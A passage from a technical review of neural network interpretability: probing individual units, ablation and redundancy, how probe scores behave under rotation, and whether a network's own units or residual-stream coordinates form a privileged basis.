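| Units read | Each active for one class | Each active for five classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 3.32 |
| 9 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

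In a real layer, we first have to find the best set of units. There are about 288 billion ways to choose five units out of 512, so researchers rarely try them all. The simplest shortcut is to score each unit separately and take the top $k$. Common scores are the difference between the unit's class averages, its mutual information with the class, and the size of its weight in a linear probe. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) ranked units in language models by probe weight.

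Ranking can go wrong in two ways. If the two best units are copies of each other, it picks both, although the copy adds nothing. It can also overlook a unit that carries no class information by itself but helps in combination with others, like the measurement in the brain-imaging example that contained only noise but cancelled the noise in the other measurement.

Greedy selection avoids both of these mistakes. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, start with the unit that best predicts held-out labels, then repeatedly add whichever unit improves the prediction most. After choosing a noisy unit, the method can add another that cancels the noise. They suspect that ranking units by probe weights is less reliable, because the weights also depend on how much each unit varies, how correlated it is with others, and how the probe is regularised.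 But because greedy selection adds one unit at a time, it can still miss a pair that is useful only together, such as the two coordinates in the crossed cats and dogs example.

Greedy selection also takes a lot of computation, because choosing ten units out of 768 requires 7,635 separate probes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reduce this computation by modelling each class's activations as a Gaussian distribution. They fit each Gaussian's mean and covariance once for all the units, and get the distribution for any subset by dropping the entries for the other units.

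Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ nonzero weights. For small $k$, an optimisation algorithm can prove that no other set of $k$ units fits the training data better. For larger $k$, they train a probe on many units, keep those with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat until $k$ units remain. To save time, both methods first keep only the units whose average activations differ most between classes. The proof therefore covers only those units, and this first step would discard a unit that helps only by cancelling noise in other units.

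Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for over 100 features of the text. In early layers, many features, such as the compound "social security", depended on combinations of units that each responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some single units seemed to track broader context, such as whether the text was Python code. Larger models needed fewer units per feature on average, but some features split into finer ones as models grew and others didn't change. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can't establish conclusively that a unit responds to only one feature.

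The number of units needed also varies between grammatical classes. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that verbs were spread over many units and interjections over fewer. Hernandez and Andreas needed more than half of BERT's units for grammatical relations when using a fixed probe.

### Is the set of units bad, or the probe?

If a probe scores poorly on ten units chosen by a ranking, the ranking may have picked the wrong units, or the probe may have made poor use of the right ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, warn against confusing the quality of a ranking with the quality of the probe that tests it. A strong probe on poorly chosen units can outscore a weak probe on well-chosen ones, so we learn little about the rankings by comparing the two scores.

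To compare rankings, a researcher can take the same number of units from each and fit the same kind of classifier to every set. Reversed and random rankings are useful baselines. If the top ten units score no better than ten random ones, a high score is due to the classifier rather than the ranking. Gurnee and colleagues address this problem by retraining a logistic regression on every set of units they select, and by proving their selection optimal where they can.

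*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that the Gaussian method's score sometimes falls when a unit is added. The true mutual information can't fall, because a classifier could always ignore the new unit. The score falls because some units don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and including them makes the model's predictions worse. A curve of scores against $k$ can therefore turn downwards even though the class information in the units is still rising.

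### The best of many units

Choosing the best unit from a large layer inflates its score. Suppose a layer has 512 independent units that carry no information about two balanced classes, and we test each with a fixed threshold on 100 inputs. Their accuracies will typically lie within five points of 50%, but the best unit will classify about 65 of the 100 inputs correctly. Its expected accuracy on fresh inputs is still 50%. The inflation is larger if we also choose each unit's threshold and preferred class on the same data.

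Testing the chosen unit on fresh inputs gives an unbiased score for that unit. We also compare the best score from the search with a chance baseline, to see whether it is higher than it would be if the units were unrelated to the labels. To get this baseline, we repeat the entire search with shuffled labels and record the best score each time.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use a baseline of this kind for language models. They study the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and record only whether each coordinate is positive or negative. They then measure how well a single coordinate's sign separates a category of words, such as animals, from the rest of the vocabulary. Their score is the average of recall and specificity, so a useless coordinate should get 0.5. To see how high the best coordinate scores by chance, they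 drew 100 random sets of 50 words and took the best coordinate for each. The 95th percentile of these best scores was between 0.63 and 0.65, depending on the model. The best coordinates for real categories averaged between 0.85 and 0.88.

A fixed cut-off is less reliable when categories are small. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, another version of the same work, counts a category of photographs as detected if any of the 768 coordinates of the vision model DINOv2 scores above 0.70. Thirty coordinates pass for primates and nine for flowers, but the dataset has only 18 photographs of primates and 11 of flowers. If the coordinates were independent and each were positive for half of all photographs, a random set of 11 photographs would put about nine coordinates above 0.70, which matches the flower count. A random set of 18 would put any coordinate above 0.70 only about a tenth of the time, so the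 primate result is convincing. The paper does report that flowers, like every other category, beat a chance baseline one layer earlier.

### Does a trained probe improve on counting signs?

*Bag of Dims* also makes the stronger claim that categories can be read from individual coordinates and that training a probe adds almost nothing. For each of 175 word categories, Nalagatla selected the coordinates whose signs separate the category well, and scored a word by how many of them had the expected sign. This count had an average AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.9997 for a trained linear probe. A probe with a hidden layer did no better than the linear one. For coordinates that separated a category fairly well, the sign of the trained weight matched the expected sign 99.9% of the time.

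The trained probe makes over 98% fewer ranking errors than the sign count. It misranks about 1 in 3,300 pairs of a positive and a negative example, while the sign count misranks about 1 in 54. The difference of 0.018 between their scores looks small because both are close to the maximum.

The sign count also reads many coordinates at once. The best single coordinate scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on average, depending on the model. The sign count is a linear classifier with equal weights, applied to the signs of the activations, and Nalagatla uses labelled examples to choose the coordinates and their expected signs. The result suggests that a classifier with enough coordinates doesn't need finely tuned weights, but not that one unit is nearly as good as a probe.

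Overfitting probably doesn't explain the high scores, because the sign count still had an AUROC of 0.990 on the language model Gemma 3-4B when Nalagatla and colleagues tested it on words held out from each category. In models with random weights, the best coordinates scored only 0.60 to 0.68, so the separation also depends on training. But the task is easy. Most of these tests present each word alone, so a model that represents which word it received already has enough information to determine the category.

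### Does removing selective units harm the network?

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by ablating it (holding its activation at a fixed value, usually zero) and measuring how much worse the network performs. Morcos and colleagues ablated each unit and compared the damage with the unit's selectivity. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. Mutual information was no better at predicting the damage.

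But overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. If a network has 100 balanced classes and ablating a unit makes it fail completely on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most one point. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that removing one unit has little effect on overall accuracy, but found that it significantly damages accuracy on a subset of classes. According to Amjad and colleagues' description of this work, removing the ten units most informative about a class from the fifth convolutional layer of a scene-classifying AlexNet lowered the network's detection of that class by more than 40% on average.

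A unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports only a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy that its removal causes in any class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. The largest loss over many classes is also partly due to chance, as is the score of the best unit in a layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all.

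#### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues argue that comparing units from different layers produces a misleading correlation between low information and importance. They ranked all the hidden units in fully connected networks by mutual information and removed them cumulatively, starting with the least informative. In networks trained on MNIST, this did more damage than removing units at random, because the least informative units were mostly in the first hidden layer. The next layer combines the general features from these units into class-specific ones, so removing the units deprived it of its input.

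Ranking units within each layer, instead of pooling the layers, reversed the pattern, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. In networks with ReLU units, removing the most informative units generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the least informative did less.

This explains the results from Amjad and colleagues' own networks well, but not everything Morcos and colleagues found. In Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks, the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage, and the later layers showed no relationship. Those networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues also report less clear results for networks with batch normalization. In addition, one study removed units one at a time and the other removed them cumulatively.

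#### What setting a unit to zero can miss

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes and ablation on the same groups of units in AlexNet and three other image classifiers. For each class and layer, they divided the units into 16 equal groups by selectivity for the class and overall activity. Probes did best on the groups that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other classes. But ablating the units that responded much less did not affect how well the network recognised the class. Ablating the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage.

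Hayne and colleagues take this as evidence that probes and the network rely on partly different units. But the choice to set units to zero may explain some of the difference. If a unit indicates a class by being inactive, it is already at or near zero on that class's images, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing there. Zeroing a highly active unit changes much more. Holding each unit at its average activation would test the inactive units more fairly. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, this did more damage overall than setting units to zero.

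### How redundancy limits ablation

Even a well-designed ablation of one unit can miss information that the network uses, because other units may carry the same information. Amjad and colleagues give two extreme examples. If two units are copies of each other, both look informative, but the network could do without one of them if the next layer's weights were adjusted. If the class depends on whether two on-off units agree, as in the crossed cats and dogs, each unit alone carries zero bits about the class, but the two together determine it. Removing either unit then destroys all the class information in the pair, even though a ranking of individual units by mutual information would place both last.

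They also infer that redundancy tends to increase with depth. In their MNIST networks, individual units were more informative in the second hidden layer than in the first, but the data processing inequality prevents the layer's total from rising, so more of the information in separate units must overlap. The overlap can be large. If 100 units each held 0.4 bits of information about which of ten balanced classes an input belongs to, their scores would add up to 40 bits, but the whole layer could hold at most 3.32 bits.

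Their networks trained on CIFAR-10 show the practical effect. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 units, the network lost its ability to classify only after they removed about 250 of the most informative ones. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Most of the 250 would therefore seem unimportant in a test that removed one unit at a time, although the network depends on them as a group. The third hidden layer was less redundant. Only about 70 of its 250 units were active, and removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

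Nalagatla and colleagues found something similar in language models. They reversed the signs of the coordinates associated with a concept while the model was running. Reversing a single coordinate had no effect, and the model became less likely to produce words for that concept only once they had reversed about 200 to 500.

Cumulative ablation reveals such shared reliance better than removing each unit on its own, but its result depends on the order of removal, and after many removals the network receives activations unlike any that occurred in training. It also doesn't show whether the network could have learned the task without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos approached that question by penalising selectivity during training.

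## Which measurements change when the activations are rotated?

Scores for individual units depend on the axes used to describe the activations, but the layer's mutual information with the class does not. A reversible transformation of the activations loses no information, so we can classify any measurement by whether it must stay the same under such transformations. Most probes give results that stay the same under some of these transformations but not others.

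### Four kinds of transformation

Let $h$ be the activations for one input and $h'$ the transformed activations. Rescaling multiplies each unit's activation by its own positive constant. Rotation computes $h'=Q^\top h$, where $Q^\top Q=I$ as before. An invertible linear map computes $h'=Bh$ for any invertible matrix $B$, so it can also stretch and shear the space. The broadest kind of transformation is any invertible function $h'=g(h)$, which can also bend the space.

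The table shows which measures keep their value when the activations are rotated, assuming that each probe is the best of its kind on the data and that the strength of any penalty stays fixed.

| Measure | Rescaling units | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between class and layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear probe without a penalty | yes | yes | yes | no |
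| Most information in any $k$ directions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear probe with an L2 penalty | no | yes | no | no |
| The same, after standardising each unit | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear probe with an L1 penalty | no | no | no | no |
| Best unpenalised probe on $k$ units | yes | no | no | no |
| Single-unit information or threshold accuracy | yes | no | no | no |
| Class selectivity index | yes | no | no | no |

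No row has "yes" for both rescaling and rotation but "no" for linear maps. Any invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a rescaling and another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure unchanged by both rescaling and rotation is therefore unchanged by every invertible linear map.

### Proofs for mutual information and linear probes

Since $g(H)$ is a function of $H$, the data processing inequality gives $I(Y;g(H))\le I(Y;H)$. Because $g$ is reversible, $H$ is also a function of $g(H)$, so the opposite inequality holds and the two quantities are equal.

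Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a general condition under which transforming the activations doesn't change the best score a probe can achieve. Suppose a probe $f$ reads the activations $h$, and a transformation $g$ turns them into $g(h)$. The probe $f\circ g^{-1}$ undoes $g$ before applying $f$, so it gives every input the same score that $f$ gave on the original activations. The best achievable score therefore can't change if the family of allowed probes contains $f\circ g^{-1}$ for every $f$ in the family and every $g$ of the kind in question.

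Linear probes meet this condition for linear maps, because

$$Wh+b=(WB^{-1})h'+b$$

The new weight matrix has the same rank as the old one, so the result also covers probes of limited rank. Every direction in the old coordinates has a counterpart in the new ones that gives each input the same value. The most information that any $k$ directions can hold therefore stays the same, and so does the highest Fisher ratio if no constant has been added to the within-class spread. Canonical correlation analysis has the same invariance, so researchers can use it to test whether two layers differ by more than a linear map.

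The exception is a probe that can separate its fitting data perfectly, because its direction then depends on the optimiser. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, suggests using the solution that an L2-penalised probe approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero. This choice is invariant to rotation but not to rescaling.

A function that bends the space can raise a linear probe's score from zero to its maximum. A linear probe gets no usable information from the crossed cats and dogs. Turning the axes by 45 degrees puts the cats at (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0) and the dogs at (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). We then add the square of the first coordinate to the second, which we can undo by subtracting it. This moves the cats up to a height of 2 and leaves the dogs where they are. A horizontal line now separates them, so the linear usable information rises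 from zero to one bit.

### How penalties depend on the axes

Ng proves that logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the penalty on squared weights used in ridge regression, makes the same predictions when it is trained and tested on rotated activations. After the rotation, the weights $WQ$ make the same predictions as $W$ did before, and they have the same sum of squares because rotation preserves length. Every probe therefore has a counterpart with the same penalised loss, so the best probe before the rotation corresponds to the best one after it.

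The argument does not hold under rescaling. If we double a unit's activations, the probe needs only half the weight on that unit to produce the same output, and the penalty on that weight falls to a quarter. An L2 probe therefore favours units with large activations.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so an early-stopped solution depends on the scale of the inputs but not on their rotation. But Adam, a popular optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its path does depend on the choice of axes.

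An L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of a probe's weights, so rotating the activations can change it. A probe that reads one unit with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. After a 45-degree rotation that mixes that unit with another, the equivalent probe has two weights of 0.71 and a penalty of 1.41. In a layer of 512 units, a random rotation raises the penalty to about 18 on average. A probe limited to one unit can't match the original after a random rotation, because the equivalent probe needs all 512 units.

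Lee and Kondor show that sparse quadratic probes have the same problem. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1+x_2$ turns the single term $x_1^2$ into three terms. In a simulation with 64 coordinates, they fitted a quadratic probe limited to 50 terms, changed the coordinates at random, and evaluated the probe on the same 50 terms without refitting it. Its $R^2$ was −18.3, whereas always guessing the average would give 0. A full quadratic probe, with its coefficients converted to the new coordinates, reproduced its old scores almost exactly. The comparison doesn't show how well a newly fitted sparse probe would have done.

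Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive constants does not change single-unit scores or the results of sparse probes. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that these are also the only linear changes before a ReLU that another linear map can undo after it. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes a trained network's own units more meaningful than other directions.

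### Standardising each unit

Researchers often divide each unit by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. This removes the L2 probe's dependence on scale but makes the probe depend on the basis.

Suppose two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and only the second carries class information. Standardising gives both a standard deviation of 1. If we rotate them by 45 degrees first, each new coordinate has a variance of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. Standardising then divides both coordinates by 7.1, which shrinks every direction equally and leaves the one that carries the class with a standard deviation of 0.14. To make the same predictions as it would without the rotation, the probe needs weights 7.1 times as large, which makes its L2 penalty 50.5 times as high.

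Whitening avoids this by rotating the activations to their principal directions before standardising them. For any invertible matrix $B$, whitening $h$ and whitening $Bh$ give the same points up to a rotation. Rotations don't affect an L2 probe's predictions, so whitening followed by an L2 probe gives the same result for $h$ and $Bh$. But whitening gives tiny variations, which may be mostly noise, the same influence as large ones.

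### A class bit and an irrelevant bit

Suppose a layer has two units. The first, $x_1$, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second, $x_2$, is +1 or −1 at random, whatever the class. The first unit carries one bit of class information and the second carries none. A 45-degree rotation gives

$$z_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The two original values agree half the time, and $z_1$ is then 1.41 or −1.41, which reveals the class. Otherwise $z_1$ is 0, and both classes are equally likely. So $z_1$ carries half a bit, and the best guess from it is right 75% of the time. The same is true of $z_2$, which reveals the class exactly when $z_1$ doesn't. Together they still carry the full bit, because their sum is 1.41 times the original class unit. A linear probe is right every time, before and after the rotation.

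This is the reverse of the first cat-and-dog example, where rotation made the best single coordinate more informative.

The class selectivity index can become undefined after a rotation. If the two units take the values 1 and 0 instead, as ReLU units might, their indices are 1 and 0 before the rotation. Afterward, $z_1$ averages 1.06 for one class and 0.35 for the other, so its index is 0.5. But $z_2$ averages 0.35 and −0.35, so computing its index would require dividing by zero. Anyone who compares selectivity before and after a rotation therefore needs a score that can handle negative activations.

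### One informative unit among 512

In a wide layer, rotation can make the best unit almost useless. Suppose a layer has 512 units and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The means of two balanced classes lie 5 standard deviations apart along the first unit. A threshold halfway between them misclassifies an input only if the noise exceeds 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so the unit classifies 99.4% of inputs correctly.

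Now we rotate the layer's activations at random. The distance between the class means along a new axis is 5 times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between that axis and the original unit. The squares of the 512 cosines add up to 1, so a typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The class means are then 0.22 apart along a typical axis, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, so the accuracy is about 54%. The largest cosine is usually around 0.14, which gives the best axis an accuracy of about 64%. A linear probe that weights each axis by its cosine still reaches 99.4%.

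The average over units rises, even though the best unit's score falls. Before the rotation, one unit holds almost a full bit and the others hold nothing, so the average is 0.002 bits per unit. After the rotation, the average is about 0.009 bits. The separate scores now add up to about 4.5 bits because the axes carry overlapping information. The rotation therefore appears to destroy class information if we look only at the best unit, and to add some if we average over all the units.

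### Why the basis matters when data are limited

A linear probe can find the class direction in any basis if it has unlimited data, but when there are few examples, it helps to know that only a few coordinates matter.

Ng calls a learning algorithm rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same when we rotate both the training examples and the test inputs. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotation-invariant, as are support vector machines with most kernels and multilayer networks trained by backpropagation from initial weights with no preferred direction. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, naive Bayes, and decision trees that split on one feature at a time are not rotation-invariant.

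His theorem concerns problems in which the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. For any rotation-invariant learner, some problem of this kind with $N$ features requires a number of examples at least proportional to $N/\epsilon$ to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ with high confidence.

The proof starts from a standard result that, for any learner, some problem with a flat boundary between the classes requires this many examples. We can rotate that problem until the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis, so that the label depends only on the first feature. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions after the rotation, so it still needs as many examples.

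Ng proves that when a few of the $N$ features are enough to predict the label, a learner with an L1 penalty needs a number of training examples that grows only with $\log N$, provided the penalty's strength is chosen using held-out data. Doubling the number of features adds only a fixed amount to this requirement, but doubles the worst-case requirement for a rotation-invariant learner. In his simulations with one relevant feature and 100 training examples, the L1 learner had a very low error rate even with 1,000 features, while the L2 learner's error rate quickly approached 50% as the number of features grew.

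The L1 penalty's advantage depends on a basis in which few coordinates matter. After a random rotation of the 512-unit layer, every coordinate carries a little of the class information, so the assumption behind the logarithmic bound no longer holds.

The lower bound for rotation-invariant learners describes the worst case, and well-separated classes can be much easier to learn. A simple rotation-invariant rule assigns each input to the class whose average is nearer. In the 512-unit example, I calculate from the stated distances and noise that this rule would be right about 86% of the time after 20 training examples, 97% after 100 and 99% after 1,000, in any basis. Choosing the best single unit from 20 examples would give about 99% accuracy in the native basis, but at most about 64% after a typical rotation.

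#### More examples than units

Rotation-invariant learners can remain at a disadvantage even with more examples than units. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) study labels drawn at random from a logistic model in which only $s$ of the $N$ weights are nonzero. They prove that with $n$ examples, a rotation-invariant learner's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible by at least a constant times $(N-1)/n$. For learners that exploit the sparsity, they give a rate of $s\log N/n$. Increasing $N$ from 50 to 500 multiplies the first quantity by about 10 and the second by about 1.6.

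The lower bound follows from the observation in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) that a rotation-invariant learner has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem. Such a learner therefore can't do better than an ideal learner that knows everything about the problem except its orientation.

To reach the faster rate, Ghosh and colleagues write each weight as a product of two numbers, $w_i=u_iv_i$, and train both by gradient descent. Each weight then grows at a speed proportional to its own size, so the useful weights become larger than the rest, and training stops before the others reach a similar size. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 50 features, five of them relevant, this method had a lower validation error than ordinary logistic regression. However, their error bound for the method also contains terms that don't shrink as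 $n$ grows, so it doesn't fully establish the faster rate they state.

The disadvantage of rotation invariance in this setting comes from randomness in the labels. A rotation-invariant method trained on the true class probabilities instead of sampled labels recovers the exact weights when there are more examples than features. Most photographs in an image dataset have a clear class, so the disadvantage may be smaller for a probe trained on them.

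Real datasets can also have meaningful axes. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) discusses tables whose columns have separate meanings, such as age and weight. A rotation-invariant learner would have to find the original orientation of the columns before it could ignore the useless ones. In an experiment with randomly rotated datasets, only the ResNets were rotation-invariant.

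### Probe stability on Pythia-70m

The proofs describe the best probe in a family rather than a fitted one. Lee and Kondor tested how much fitted probes vary on Pythia-70m, a small language model whose hidden states have 512 dimensions. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and kept the 29 directions that these probes could read. They then applied 20 random affine maps, each an invertible linear map plus a shift, to those 29 coordinates and retrained every type of probe after each one.

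The table gives the average AUROC on five targets that combine grammatical properties, and its standard deviation across the changes of basis.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Standard deviation across bases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| Linear terms plus one product of two linear scores | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
| Linear terms plus the square of each coordinate | 0.978 | 0.0030 |
| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
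| Small neural network | 0.848 | 0.1883 |

The linear probe's score hardly changed, although stretching the coordinates could have affected it because the probe had an L2 penalty.

The other results don't closely match the theoretical invariances. In theory, a probe that can square only individual coordinates depends on the basis and a full quadratic probe doesn't, yet the full quadratic probe's scores varied slightly more. The small neural network's scores varied by far the most, even though its first layer can compensate for any affine change. Its low average and large variation suggest that training sometimes failed. A score may therefore change with the basis because of how the probe was fitted, even when the family of probes is invariant.

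The experiment also provides little evidence about rotating a layer's own units, because it started from 29 directions that linear probes had already selected rather than from the model's 512 native coordinates. The comparison in the table also included no sparse or single-unit probes.

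## Are a trained network's own units special directions?

In the invented 512-unit layer, one unit carried almost all the class information because we placed the difference between the classes along its axis. A trained network may instead spread this information over directions with no particular relation to its units. A random rotation would then hardly change how much class information the best single axis carries. Researchers test this by rotating a trained layer's activations and checking whether the scores for individual axes fall.

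In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual units were no more meaningful than random directions. They collected the images that activated a unit most strongly, and the images that lay furthest along a random direction in the same layer. The images within each collection seemed to share a theme. But they judged the themes by eye from a few top images, and Gale and colleagues later showed how much a unit's top images can overstate its selectivity.

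### Rotating AlexNet

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. Their method compares every unit with more than a thousand visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, on images that people have labelled, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, it finds the level that the feature map exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marks the parts of each image above that level. The unit's score for a concept is the intersection over union:

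$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels both marked and labelled}}{\text{pixels marked, labelled or both}}$$

Both totals cover the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since marked and labelled regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their area. The result for a layer is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten lamp detectors count as one concept.

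Bau and colleagues applied this method to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. Human raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of the layer's 256 units, and they accepted 71% of the method's labels for those units. After a random rotation of the 256 channels, the rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts than the original units.

They also tried partial rotations. A rotation $Q$ in many dimensions turns each of several planes through its own angle. $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane through a fraction $\alpha$ of that angle, so $\alpha=0$ leaves the units unchanged and $\alpha=1$ applies the full rotation. The number of detected concepts fell as $\alpha$ increased.

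The count should have stayed about the same if meaningful directions were everywhere, as Szegedy and colleagues believed. Duplication may explain part of the fall, because the count also drops when many rotated axes detect the same concept. Even so, the units covered far more concepts than random axes did. The experiment didn't compare the units with the best possible axes, and it counted visual concepts instead of the classes the network had learned.

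### What ReLU has to do with it

ReLU is a likely reason for the result. Godfrey and colleagues proved that reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors are the only linear changes before ReLU that a linear map after it can undo. They also proved that the unit axes, in either direction, are the only finite set of directions that these changes simply reorder. ReLU therefore singles out the unit axes mathematically, but this doesn't guarantee that training will give them a meaning.

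In a small experiment, Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer convolutional network with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and changed the inputs to one of its ReLU layers. They froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers, which recovered much more accuracy when the inputs were reordered and rescaled than when they were randomly rotated. Bau and colleagues had instead rotated a layer's output, and the next layer can undo that rotation.

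Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the Network Dissection test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU at the end of each block of layers. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function there. Rotation made the standard network's axes less interpretable. The number of interpretable axes stayed the same in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in the ConvNeXt.

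The modified ResNet-50 gives the better comparison, since a ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in other ways too. Both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so a rotation could remove fewer of them. But this can't explain why rotation increased the number in the ConvNeXt and in a convolutional layer inside the modified ResNet's blocks. By this measure, the units in those layers were worse than random axes.

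By the same reasoning, networks trained from different random seeds might learn similar units in a different order and at different scales. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. When the adapter between them could only reorder and rescale channels, the combined network lost less than 10 points of accuracy at all but one of the ReLU layers. With an unrestricted linear adapter, it lost almost no accuracy. Reordering and rescaling therefore matched the two networks' channels only partially.

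### Three meanings of "privileged"

Network Dissection tests whether axes match concepts that people can name, and joining two networks tests whether the same axes appear in both. Researchers call a basis privileged if it has either property, but de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, point out that the two properties are independent. Two networks could share a unit that matches no known concept, or one network could have a unit for cats while another spreads the same information over hundreds of units.

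Work on transformers also uses "privileged" in a statistical sense, for a basis in which some coordinates behave unusually, for example by taking extreme values. Such a coordinate does not have to match a concept or recur in another network.

### Extreme values in the residual stream

A transformer's residual stream has no activation function of its own. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. We could therefore rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate, so no coordinate should be special.

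Dettmers, however, reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the model's 1,280 residual coordinates sometimes took values above 6 or below −6.

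To avoid choosing a cut-off, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. For the $N$ activations $h_i$ of one token, with mean $\bar h$, it is

$$\frac{\frac1N\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^4}{\left(\frac1N\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\right)^2}$$

If a model stores its features along random directions, every coordinate is a sum of many small contributions, so the coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If instead 1,279 coordinates are draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the axes, adding about 0.56 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The real model's kurtosis was also far above 3 before a random rotation and almost exactly 3 afterwards.

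Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the extreme values. One candidate was layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers that scales each coordinate separately, but the extreme values remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Rounding errors also seemed an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss.

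They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers computed with. When each read or write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared there too. Both models performed as well as the original, so the extreme values seem to be an unnecessary by-product of training.

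That left the optimiser Adam, whose steps depend on the choice of axes, as the main suspected cause. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent changes the first weight 30 times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient has components of about 2.2 and 2.1. Adam's first step still changes both coordinates about equally, but the step is now almost straight along the gradient. Gradient descent moves along the gradient with either set of axes.

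Elhage and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Training the same model without Adam tests this directly. In a transformer with 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 3 with stochastic gradient descent, though both versions reached the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam causes the extreme values, at least in a small model, but it doesn't establish that the affected coordinates carry any particular meaning.

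### Matching axes across networks and brains

To test whether axes recur, Khosla and colleagues devised a score that depends on individual axes. De Varda and colleagues use a version of it that works as follows. Let $X$ be the activations of one network, and $Y$ those of another network or of a brain, for the same inputs. On one part of the inputs, we match each of the $d_Y$ units in $Y$ to the axis of $X$ that is most strongly correlated with it, whether positively or negatively. We then average the correlations of these pairs on fresh inputs:

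$$s(X,Y)=\frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y}\rho\big(\sigma_j X_{i(j)},\,Y_j\big)$$

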